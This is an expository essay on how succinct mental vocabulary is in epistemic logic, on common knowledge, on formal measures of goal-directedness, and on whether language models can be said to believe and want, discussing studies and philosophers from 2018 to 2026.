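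Writing out "everyone knows" for three processes takes much more space when the phrase is nested. "Everyone knows that everyone knows that p" expands to nine statements, from "1 knows that 1 knows that p" to "3 knows that 3 knows that p". Each further nesting triples the number, so ten nestings give 3¹⁰, or 59,049 statements, each containing "knows" ten times. The formula is shorter if it isn't fully multiplied out, but it still has 206,669 symbols, counting each letter, each "and" and each K once. With E it has eleven symbols, or 41 if each E has to name the three processes.

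A long expansion can have a short equivalent. The list of states for the first version of the twenty-cell machine ran to 3,500 pages, but it was equivalent to "cell 7 holds 1". So logicians use a stricter standard. *The Relative Succinctness and Expressiveness of Modal Logics Can Be Arbitrarily Complex* (Schnoor, 2014) defines one logic as exponentially more succinct than another if it has a series of formulas whose length grows steadily, while the length of even their shortest equivalents in the other logic grows exponentially.

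In 2013 Tim French, Wiebe van der Hoek, Petar Iliev and Barteld Kooi proved that adding "everybody knows" to a logic of individual knowledge makes it exponentially more succinct, meaning that some short formulas using the phrase have only exponentially longer equivalents without it. They used a game in which a single player builds a formula piece by piece. The formula must be true of every model in one collection and false of every model in another. The size of the finished game is the size of the formula, so if every finished game is large, there is no short formula.

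The result depends on which models the formulas have to agree on. If there is no restriction on which states an agent may consider possible, it holds for two or more agents. The definition for distributed systems gives only models that obey S5, and for those the 2013 proof needs more than three agents. The S5 laws shorten the expansion because "1 knows that 1 knows that p" is equivalent to "1 knows that p", so we can drop every chain in which the same process appears twice in a row. For three processes and ten nestings, this leaves 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536 chains. For two processes, it leaves only the two alternating chains, one starting with each process, so the expansion does not grow exponentially.

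The theorem compares two logics for writing down facts about knowledge, and both contain "knows", so it doesn't prove that mental words are required for brevity. It also assumes that a repeated part has to be written out in full each time. Without that assumption, someone could write "let q be the statement that 1, 2 and 3 each know p, let r be the statement that 1, 2 and 3 each know q", and so on for ten short lines. This version takes 51 symbols plus the names, and it never uses "everybody knows".

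One can also drop "knows" and stay brief. Two global states are neighbours if at least one process has the same local state in both. "Everyone knows that everyone knows ... that p", with ten nestings, is true in a state exactly when p is true in every state that can be reached from it in ten or fewer steps between neighbours. The engineer defines "neighbour" by comparing local states, without borrowing the rules for using "knows", so the structure comes from the machines. This answers a defender of mental vocabulary who objects that "neighbour" is just "knows" under another name, like "blorps" for "believes".

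Schnoor also showed that logics cannot always be ranked by brevity. There are infinite collections of logics that can all express the same things, in which each logic is exponentially more succinct than every other. This is possible because each is briefer for different facts. Anyone who says that mental vocabulary is required for brevity therefore has to say which facts they want to state briefly.

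### Common knowledge

Nested knowledge can affect what people do. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Vardi, opens with a puzzle about muddy children. In the smallest version, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has worked out that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead.

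Both children already knew what the father announced. But neither knew that the other knew it, because each thought they might be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. The announcement made the fact common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

"Everybody knows that p" abbreviates a finite statement about each knower, but no finite formula about single knowers is equivalent to "it is common knowledge that p". The smoke detector and the panel show why. Suppose the panel acknowledges the detector's message, the detector acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until the line loses a message. In state 0 there is no fire. In state 1 there is a fire and the line loses the first message, in state 2 it loses the second, and so on. Whoever sent the lost message can't tell whether it arrived, and so can't tell that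 state from the next. In state 1 the panel has received nothing, so it doesn't know about the fire. In state 2, after one delivery, everyone knows about the fire, but not everyone knows that everyone knows, because state 0 is only two steps away. Each further delivery adds exactly one more level of "everyone knows that".

The truth of a formula with ten nested uses of "knows" depends only on states within ten steps. After a thousand deliveries, such a formula has the same truth value in this system as in one where the chain never leads back to a state without a fire. The fire is common knowledge only in the second system, so the formula can't express common knowledge. The same is true of formulas with any other fixed number of nestings.

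The words "it is common knowledge that p" are thus required by definition relative to a language that has only "1 knows", "2 knows", "and", "or" and "not", because that language cannot express "any number of steps". A language that can express this does not need the words, since p is common knowledge in a state when p is true in every state that one can reach from it by any number of steps between neighbours. The missing phrase has nothing special to do with minds. First-order logic cannot define "reachable" from "neighbour" for the same reason that it cannot define "ancestor" from "parent", and Frege's method defines both.

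*Common knowledge revisited* describes a puzzle. When something becomes common knowledge, everyone involved must learn infinitely many new facts. Described in terms of states, this does not require infinitely many events. If the line never fails and delivers messages at once, state 1 is no longer possible, nothing connects a state with a fire to the state without one, and a single message makes the fire common knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a human version, in which Ann e-mails Bob about a dinner. However many replies they send, one of them can't be sure that the last was read, so they would do better to talk by phone.

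In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses used common knowledge to analyse a problem in which two generals will win only if they attack together, but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. They proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, their attack is common knowledge between them. They also proved that where communication isn't guaranteed, nothing becomes common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any communication. As Halpern explains in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, the two theorems together imply that the generals will never attack, since they have no plans to do so at the start.

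The impossibility doesn't depend on the word "knows". *Common knowledge revisited* credits the result to Yemini and Cohen; Halpern and Moses found a new, "knowledge-based" proof. It can also be proved directly. If a plan leads both generals to attack after a certain number of messengers have arrived, the general who sent the last messenger would still attack if the enemy had captured that messenger, because the general's local state would be the same. A correct plan then requires the other general to attack too. Repeating the argument removes the messengers one at a time, until both generals attack after no messages at all, which the starting conditions rule out.

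This proof deals only with the generals. Halpern and Moses prove separately that a joint attack requires common knowledge and that an unreliable line can't produce it, so a designer can apply either theorem elsewhere. The second implies, for instance, that no exchange of acknowledgements will make the fire common knowledge between the detector and the panel, whatever they are supposed to do about it. This partly supports the view that explanation requires the concept. A critic can restate both theorems in terms of reachable states without making them less general, but Halpern and Moses found them by asking what the generals know.

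## Measuring when descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals do better, 2018 to 2026

An exact definition of "knows" doesn't settle whether a particular machine is worth describing in mental terms. Dennett thought it was if the description predicted the machine's behaviour reliably, but he didn't say how reliable the predictions had to be, or how much longer a description could be in exchange for greater accuracy. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to measure the advantage of mental descriptions. The early work is mostly about goals, because computer scientists already had mathematical tools for them from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward. In 2026, researchers began to test in a similar way whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps.

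### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two ways of describing the same system. A device description states directly what the system does after each sequence of inputs. An agent description states a goal, and the observer predicts that the system will do whatever would best achieve it.

There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues averaged over each kind. Every device d has a weight w_d, which is its probability before the observer has seen anything, and it gives some probability to the outputs y that the system produced in response to the inputs x. The device mixture is the weighted average

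M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x).

The agent mixture, M_g, is the same kind of average over goals. If the observer starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

Orseau and colleagues accept that one can describe any physical system with or without mentioning beliefs and goals. The probability that a system is an agent is therefore subjective and depends on the weights the observer chose.

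They tried this on a gridworld, a small simulated map with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations, and a device is a table that gives a move for each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. In the agent descriptions, the triangle knows the map and its own position, and it takes the shortest path to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes.

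Both mixtures make better predictions as they accumulate evidence. The device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4 the first time the triangle is in a given situation. If the triangle has made the same move there k times and no other, the probability of that move rises to (k + 1)/(k + 4), which is 79% after ten repetitions. The agent mixture does well when the moves lead towards a goal. If a path has 20 steps, and each is the only best move towards the magenta balloon, the mixture gives the path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21, or 1 in 84. The 1/4 is the weight of that goal, and the 1/21 comes from averaging over all possible error rates. A triangle that moved at random would follow the same path about once in a trillion attempts.

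Orseau and colleagues reported negative log likelihoods, the natural logarithms of these probabilities with the sign reversed. A lower figure means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
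| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of 6.85, as on the straight path to the magenta balloon, means that the observed moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. For running in circles, the odds favour a device by more than 200 million to one. The triangle that took a long detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because a device would have had trouble reaching it at all.

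The figure for switching balloons depends on letting the agent change its goal. With a fixed goal, the agent mixture scored 92.14, worse than the device mixture. An observer can always keep an agent description by supposing that the goal has changed, but the method penalizes this by giving each switch a low probability.

The method gives the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device. But giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either mixture. A high probability of being a device may mean only that the agent description is even worse than the device description.

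The comparison also favours agents because the agent descriptions include the map and the device descriptions don't. An engineer could add a description of a device that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest route to the magenta balloon. This description would predict the straight path as well as the agent description does, without saying that the triangle wants anything. A defender of mental vocabulary could reply, as before, that this is the same description in different words.

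### The price of an interpreter

Orseau and colleagues also considered a much larger class of devices, those whose behavior a computer program can compute. They gave each description a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a variant of a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. As in Dennett's account of patterns, descriptions are compared by their total length.

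Agent descriptions are sometimes far shorter than mechanical ones. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a neural network that can pick good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues thought the two kinds of description were about equally simple for a thermostat.

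But a result called the invariance theorem limits the advantage. Suppose that someone translates a program from one general-purpose programming language into another. They can always do it by writing an interpreter, a program in the second language that runs programs written in the first, and attaching the original program to it. The shortest description in the second language is therefore longer by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. Goals work like programs in this respect. One can write an interpreter that takes any goal and calculates the best action after each input. The interpreter and the goal together are a device description, so

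length as a device ≤ length as an agent + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter.

For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to state the rules of go and the aim of winning, and 20,000 bits to write the interpreter. Then a device description of 21,000 bits makes the same predictions as the agent description. The gap cannot exceed 20,000 bits, however many games the observer watches.

This gives a precise sense to McCarthy's remark that ascribing beliefs and wants is perhaps never logically required. Anyone can avoid the agent description by accepting a fixed number of extra bits. That number can still be large, and a gap of 20,000 bits would make the agent description 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. The extra bits also add up across many machines. A thousand separate device descriptions of 21,000 bits each take 21 million bits, but writing the interpreter once and then stating a goal for each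 machine takes only 1.02 million. Having a vocabulary of goals is much like having written the interpreter once. The device description that the theorem guarantees also contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, which are the sort of thing McCarthy meant by qualities "isomorphic" to mental ones. There may be a shorter device description with a different structure, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

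The bound also ignores computing time, even though an interpreter that chose go moves by working through every possible continuation would never finish a game. Orseau and colleagues mention an alternative, the speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight and greatly weakens the theorem. It creates the opposite problem, because almost everything may look like an agent if devices are penalized for computing time and agents are not penalized for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the goal's length twice, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ), but they offer this only as an example, and a different penalty would move the line between agents and devices.

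Nozick's Martians have unlimited time, so using goals could shorten their descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorem doesn't apply to McCarthy's robots in the Game of Life, because their time is limited.

### Scoring a mouse

Another measure of a goal description's value is how much better it predicts behavior than a random guess. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, sees cheese on the left or the right, and moves one way or the other. They assumed that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1.

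This doesn't yet predict what the mouse will do, because it may be more or less competent. MacDermott and colleagues therefore used a family of predictions with one adjustable number, β. The probability that the mouse makes move d when the cheese is at s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)),

where U is the expected value of a move and the sum runs over all the moves available. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always makes the best move. Among all the ways of behaving that get the mouse a given amount of cheese on average, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. The score for goal-directedness is the average log probability of the mouse's actual moves under the best choice of β, minus the average under random guessing.

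Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, which predicts that rate. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give that mouse's score a minus sign.

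They proved that multiplying all the values by the same nonzero number doesn't change the score, and that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. If the goal is unknown, one can compute the score for every value function in some class and take the highest. They tested both versions in a grid of 40 squares, where a simulated walker has to reach one corner without being blown off a cliff. The more often the walker moved at random, the lower it scored. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, a perfect walker's score for reaching the target fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. But its highest score over all goals stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved like a walker whose goal was to reach only those.

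The score compares a goal description with guessing, so a high score doesn't show that the description is better than a mechanical one. A thermostat would get a high score for keeping the room at 20 degrees if its switching were nearly always right, although a control engineer can describe it just as briefly in mechanical terms. The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum, because one can always say that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

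### Which goal the mouse has

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples concern goals that the mouse's behaviour cannot affect. If the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders about does as well at finding cheese as any other, so they say the definition makes every mouse goal-directed towards cheese. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't do better than one that moves at random. These examples do little to weaken the definition, because in both every way of behaving has the same expected value and so scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues had already said that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not necessarily a lack of the goal.

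Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a grid with one piece of cheese these goals lead to the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues had proved a related result. If the mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing where the mouse and the cheese end up, then its score for wanting that final arrangement is at least as high as its score for wanting to eat. So one can't conclude from the scores that the mouse wants to eat rather than just to be next to the cheese. McCarthy's criteria had the same problem with the porch lamp, whose beliefs might be about darkness or only about a low light reading. Further tests, such as replacing the cheese with other food, can separate some of these goals. But Rajcic and Søgaard can always raise another question, such as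 whether the mouse would go for cheese it could eat only tomorrow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid and let them compete. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the method of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't allow for this circular dependence. Game theorists have ways to deal with it, but the calculation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goal-directedness hard to calculate, but, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

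Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, considered two ways of producing a rule of behaviour. One is to pick a rule at random. The other is to pick a reward at random and then find a rule that is nearly the best way to get it. They defined a rule's goal-directedness as how many times more likely it is to come from the second process than from the first, and trained classifiers to estimate this. For language models they used a substitute. They trained copies of a model on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every piece of the text and others on only one randomly chosen piece. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activity, and it still worked on models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the frequency of correction leaves a detectable trace, but it is much less clear that the trace has anything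 to do with goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a similar test with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers given the networks' connection strengths did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This recalls the "chaotically disjunctive" networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. It doesn't conflict with Xu and Rivera's result, because they looked at activity rather than connection strengths. Rajcic and Søgaard also conceded that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. Running the networks on a few examples would probably have been enough to tell the two groups apart.

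They concluded that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept nearly all of this. Once someone has chosen the outcomes and values, the mouse's score of 0.19 doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the method doesn't determine which outcomes to choose.

### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked which combinations of beliefs and goals one can consistently ascribe to a system, given complete knowledge of how it would behave. An ascription consists of an imaginary environment, which represents the system's supposed beliefs about the world, and a success signal, which represents its supposed goal. They count an ascription as permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment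 doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

Every system has a trivial permissible ascription, in which it believes that success is impossible whatever it does, so that anything it does is optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves the stronger result that any system whose behaviour isn't random has an ascription under which that behaviour is the only optimal one. In this ascription, the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour leads to "doom", an environment in which it can never succeed. The porch lamp, for example, would be said to believe that it can never succeed if it ever fails to light when both its cells hold 1, or ever lights when they don't. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal behaviour, because a mixture of two ways of acting never does better than the better of the two.

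McGregor and colleagues concluded that people can't identify agents merely by looking for behaviour that is optimal for some goal, and saw this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach. A fairly good reply is that a goal of avoiding doom has to include a full description of what the system does, so it is about as long as the device description, and a method that favours short goals will give it little weight. McCarthy's preference for schemes with fewer beliefs would have a similar effect. But the construction also limits how much description length can favour either kind of description. Adding an interpreter of fixed length turns any agent description into a device description, and adding "or else doom", which also has a fixed length, turns the description of any device whose behaviour isn't random into an agent description.

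The framework also shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a robot makes a first move that succeeds 90% of the time. If the move succeeds, the robot ends up in room X, where pressing button A would bring a second success. If the move fails, the robot ends up in room Y, where pressing button B would bring a first success. The robot can't tell the rooms apart, and it only needs to succeed once. It should press B, because if it is in room X it has already succeeded. An observer could say that the robot is certain it is in room Y, or that it thinks room X is far more likely but doesn't care about succeeding twice. Both ascriptions are permissible, and they predict the same behaviour.

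McGregor and colleagues say their framework offers no way to tell which ascription is better or more natural, though they suspect the answer involves limits on memory and calculation. Researchers trying to detect deception by AI systems have met the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many similar ascriptions may give identical predictions in the situations that matter, which may limit how precisely anyone can say what a system believes. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* was still inviting mathematicians to find definitions of "goal" and "belief" that people could use to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it has none.

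### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

A more modest test is to pick one question on which a language model might have a belief, and see whether ascribing that belief predicts its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment and predicts which of two groups had the higher average result.

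For each case they asked 16 separate questions about the same unknown fact. Three were about how likely it was, to be answered with a number, one of five ranges, or words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 required a decision. One was simply whether to act, for example by screening the patient. Four gave a probability above which to act, four offered a bet, and four stated how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other. These last three kinds of question set the same thresholds. A bet that gains r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 1/(r + 1). The same threshold applies if missing an ill patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. With r at 2, 4, 9 and 19, the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

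Smolin and Wilder supposed that behind all 16 answers lies one number for each case, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each type of decision j, the probability of a yes depends on z through

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). They estimated α and β for each type of decision from one set of cases. As an illustration, suppose β is 3 and the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2. Then it says yes 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 83% of the time when z is 0.3. A larger β would make the switch sharper. They tied z to the probability the model states, so that its statements should average z, with some scatter.

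To test this, they took new cases, inferred z from the three statements of likelihood, and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. The most capable models had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers (R²). Less capable models did much worse. For the best models, the single probability they stated when asked was almost as informative as all their other answers together, and accounted for over 90% of the predictive success.

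The predictions also carried over to kinds of questions that had not been used to estimate the relation between z and decisions. Smolin and Wilder estimated this relation from two of the framings and predicted answers in the third, then did the same with domains. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions for the weaker models lost more accuracy, partly because the framing affected those models' decisions. They often required a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold.

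Smolin and Wilder then made the hypothesis more flexible. They gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and in a separate test they let the answers depend on z through a flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so one number was enough, at least for these questions.

### Whether to call the number a belief

Requiring β to be positive means that a higher z must make yes more likely on every decision. Without this requirement, a single number would explain nothing, because one could store the 13 yes-or-no decisions in the binary digits of z and "predict" each decision by reading off its digit. If each decision had an exact threshold, and the model said yes whenever z was above it, the decisions could form at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns, depending on how many thresholds z exceeded. Real answers are noisier, but the strongest models come fairly close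 to acting on thresholds.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out what must be true if a model's stated probabilities are the beliefs of an agent that acts nearly rationally. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Its choices should also contain no information about the illness beyond what is in the stated probability. If a model gives a hundred patients the same 30% probability of illness, and those it chooses to screen turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its choices contain information that the stated probability left out. In tests on medical tasks, models' choices did contain somewhat more information than their stated probabilities, though the difference was small for the strongest models.

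They also allowed the agent's preferences to depend only on its action and whether the patient is ill. If an agent could have a separate preference for every patient, one could explain any set of decisions by saying that it wanted to screen exactly the patients it screened, without ascribing to it any belief about illness. The restriction rules out such explanations, which are of the same kind as the porch lamp's fear of doom.

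Even so, a very simple machine could pass. A hospital could write a short program that calculates a risk score from age, diabetes and blood pressure and compares it with a threshold the user sets. One hidden number would fully account for its decisions. McCarthy might have said that the program believes a patient is probably ill, and Searle would have denied it, just as they disagreed about the thermostat. Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle this. They write that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that these are evidence of belief.

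The results do support something more specific than a hidden variable. Someone who treats z as a degree of belief can work out the threshold from the payoffs and predict the response to a new bet, which they could not do if they knew only that 16 answers vary together. For the strongest models, this works even in an unfamiliar domain. Such a model keeps its information separate from its goals, like the household controller. However, "estimated probability" would support the same predictions as "degree of belief", so the results favour a structure without settling what to call it.

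The study also leaves out much of what people expect of beliefs. Each case concerns one unknown fact, so nothing tests whether a model draws consequences from several beliefs together, as McCarthy's criteria require. The goals came from the prompts, so the results reveal little about any goals of the model's own. It also isn't obvious what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The degree of belief therefore belongs partly to the trained model and partly to a particular conversation.

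Unlike Orseau and colleagues in their work on the triangle, Smolin and Wilder didn't compare their predictions with those of a purely mechanical alternative. Freedman and Toni (2026) used something close to one in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They asked language models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Then they fitted a formula that multiplies the difference between the options on each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, the total is −0.5, which means a 38% chance of choosing A. The formula has only five numbers for each model and type of decision, and it predicted 80.4% of choices in new cases.

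Freedman and Toni read those numbers as the model's priorities, but reading them simply as weights in a formula gives the same predictions. When they asked the models which attribute had mattered most, the answer matched the largest term in the formula only 61% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. They call this "superficial belief", meaning that a model acts as if it had priorities but can report them only imperfectly.

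## Whether to say that language models believe and want, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can measure how well a degree of belief predicts a language model's answers without deciding whether to call it a belief. But anyone who describes these models to other people has to decide whether to use mental words. Since 2022, proposals from philosophers and computer scientists have ranged from avoiding "believes" except as shorthand to using mental words for language models just as we use them for one another.

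### Reminders of how the system works

Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, asked people to keep reminding themselves what these systems do. He distinguished the bare model, which calculates which words are likely to follow a piece of text, from the product built around it. A likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "Neil Armstrong", and a likely continuation of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction is "the Shire". The model does the same thing in both cases, although the first answer is a fact about the world and the second is a fact about a novel. Shanahan concluded that the bare model has no notion of truth, and that knowing which words usually follow others is different from knowing a fact. For example, someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little"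 doesn't state a fact that they could know.

Shanahan then compared a person, Bob, with BOT, a simple question-answering program built around a language model. Alice asks each of them which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Unlike BOT, Bob means to inform Alice, and he can look the answer up or argue about it with her. Shanahan still allowed Alice to say casually that BOT knew the answer, just as people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. Such talk about phones and mail servers is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. People are more easily confused about language models, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers.

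When Shanahan asks whether a system "really" believes something, he means whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about how the system works. The answer can therefore change as the systems change. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denied that his earlier paper was reductionist. He considered a series of systems, with BOT among the simplest, and held that "belief" needs fewer caveats as the systems become more sophisticated. Many products now search the web, run programs and correct their answers when a program fails, so his point that BOT has no way to check anything doesn't apply to them.

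Shanahan's argument about the bare model is also open to question, because what developers train a system to do doesn't determine what it represents. In a reply cited in the philosopher Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate beliefs may well be useful for predicting text. A model continuing a description of a journey from Prague to Toronto will do better if something inside it corresponds to where those cities are. Shanahan had considered this kind of reply, and answered that the bare model still can't compare its words with anything outside them. But a prisoner in a dark cell can't check much either, and still has beliefs. Shanahan's answer would be stronger if he required that a believer could have checked at some time, as the prisoner could.

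### New names for new things

If language models have no beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation of why their text makes sense. One suggestion is that the models resemble libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view "bibliotechnism". A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the wind blew the page into the copier, because an author wrote the original.

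Language models also write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnists can explain this. They imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names from its data, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words and grammar come from people.

New names are harder to explain. If a user asks a model to draw a creature out of typed characters and name it, the model might call it Brolix and later remark that Brolix has two tails. "Brolix" seems to refer to the drawing, but the word can't have inherited this reference from the training data, where nobody used it for that drawing. When a person names something, the name refers to it because the person intends it to. If the model has intentions too, they can explain the reference in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald conclude from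 such cases that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They stress that interpretationism doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent.

According to Lederman and Mahowald, someone who is unsure about interpretationism should still become somewhat more confident that models have these states. Suppose Carla thinks interpretationism has a 50% chance of being true. Before hearing about new names, she thought models had a 40% chance of having beliefs if it is true and 10% if it isn't, or 25% overall. If learning about them raises the 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, her overall figure becomes 45%.

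In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that the outputs are therefore meaningless. A user who reaches the station by following a model's directions might disagree. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the user supplied the meaning, as someone might when windblown sand seems to spell a word. That answer is less convincing when one program creates a name for a file and another uses the name to find it, with no person reading either message. But an engineer can explain that case without intentions, by saying that both programs track which name goes with which file.

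### From one answer to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the full use of mental vocabulary for language models. They start from things anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They then add a chain of ordinary connections: anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows something about it, and anything that knows something also believes it; answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that language models are complete cognitive agents.

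Cappelen and Dever accuse many sceptics of making a simple mistake when they go from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also money. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an explanation. Anyone with the model's numbers and enough computing power can reproduce its output exactly, so deducing the output doesn't require mental words. But nobody has a general account, in terms of those numbers, of why the model gets so many questions right.

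Cappelen and Dever treat answers as evidence of a mind, but they don't claim that having a mind consists in answering. This lets them accept thought experiments such as Searle's Chinese room. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we suspect Jones, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. But the knife is much weaker evidence if we learn that somebody in town has been putting knives into bystanders' hands. Similarly, developers train language models on text by people who have beliefs, so we should expect the models to write like believers whether or not they have beliefs.

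That explains a model's style better than it explains why the model gets things right. Cappelen and Dever describe a sceptic, Adam, who agrees that Claude, Anthropic's model, answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knew the answer. They argue that this denial makes the correct answer look like a fluke and gives Adam no reason to ask Claude about geography again. Adam could reply that he trusts an atlas without thinking that it knows anything. But the atlas's publisher checked its information about Spain, whereas a model may be answering a question that nobody has asked before.

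Cappelen and Dever argue that "ChatGPT understands the question" is not loose talk, partly because people have no more precise statement to fall back on. By contrast, someone who says it's three o'clock at two minutes to three can give the exact time if pressed. If Cappelen and Dever are right, most speakers need the mental words in practice, whatever the words turn out to mean. An engineer could say that the model gives "Paris" a 97% probability of coming next, but that describes only one of the many answers that "understands" covers.

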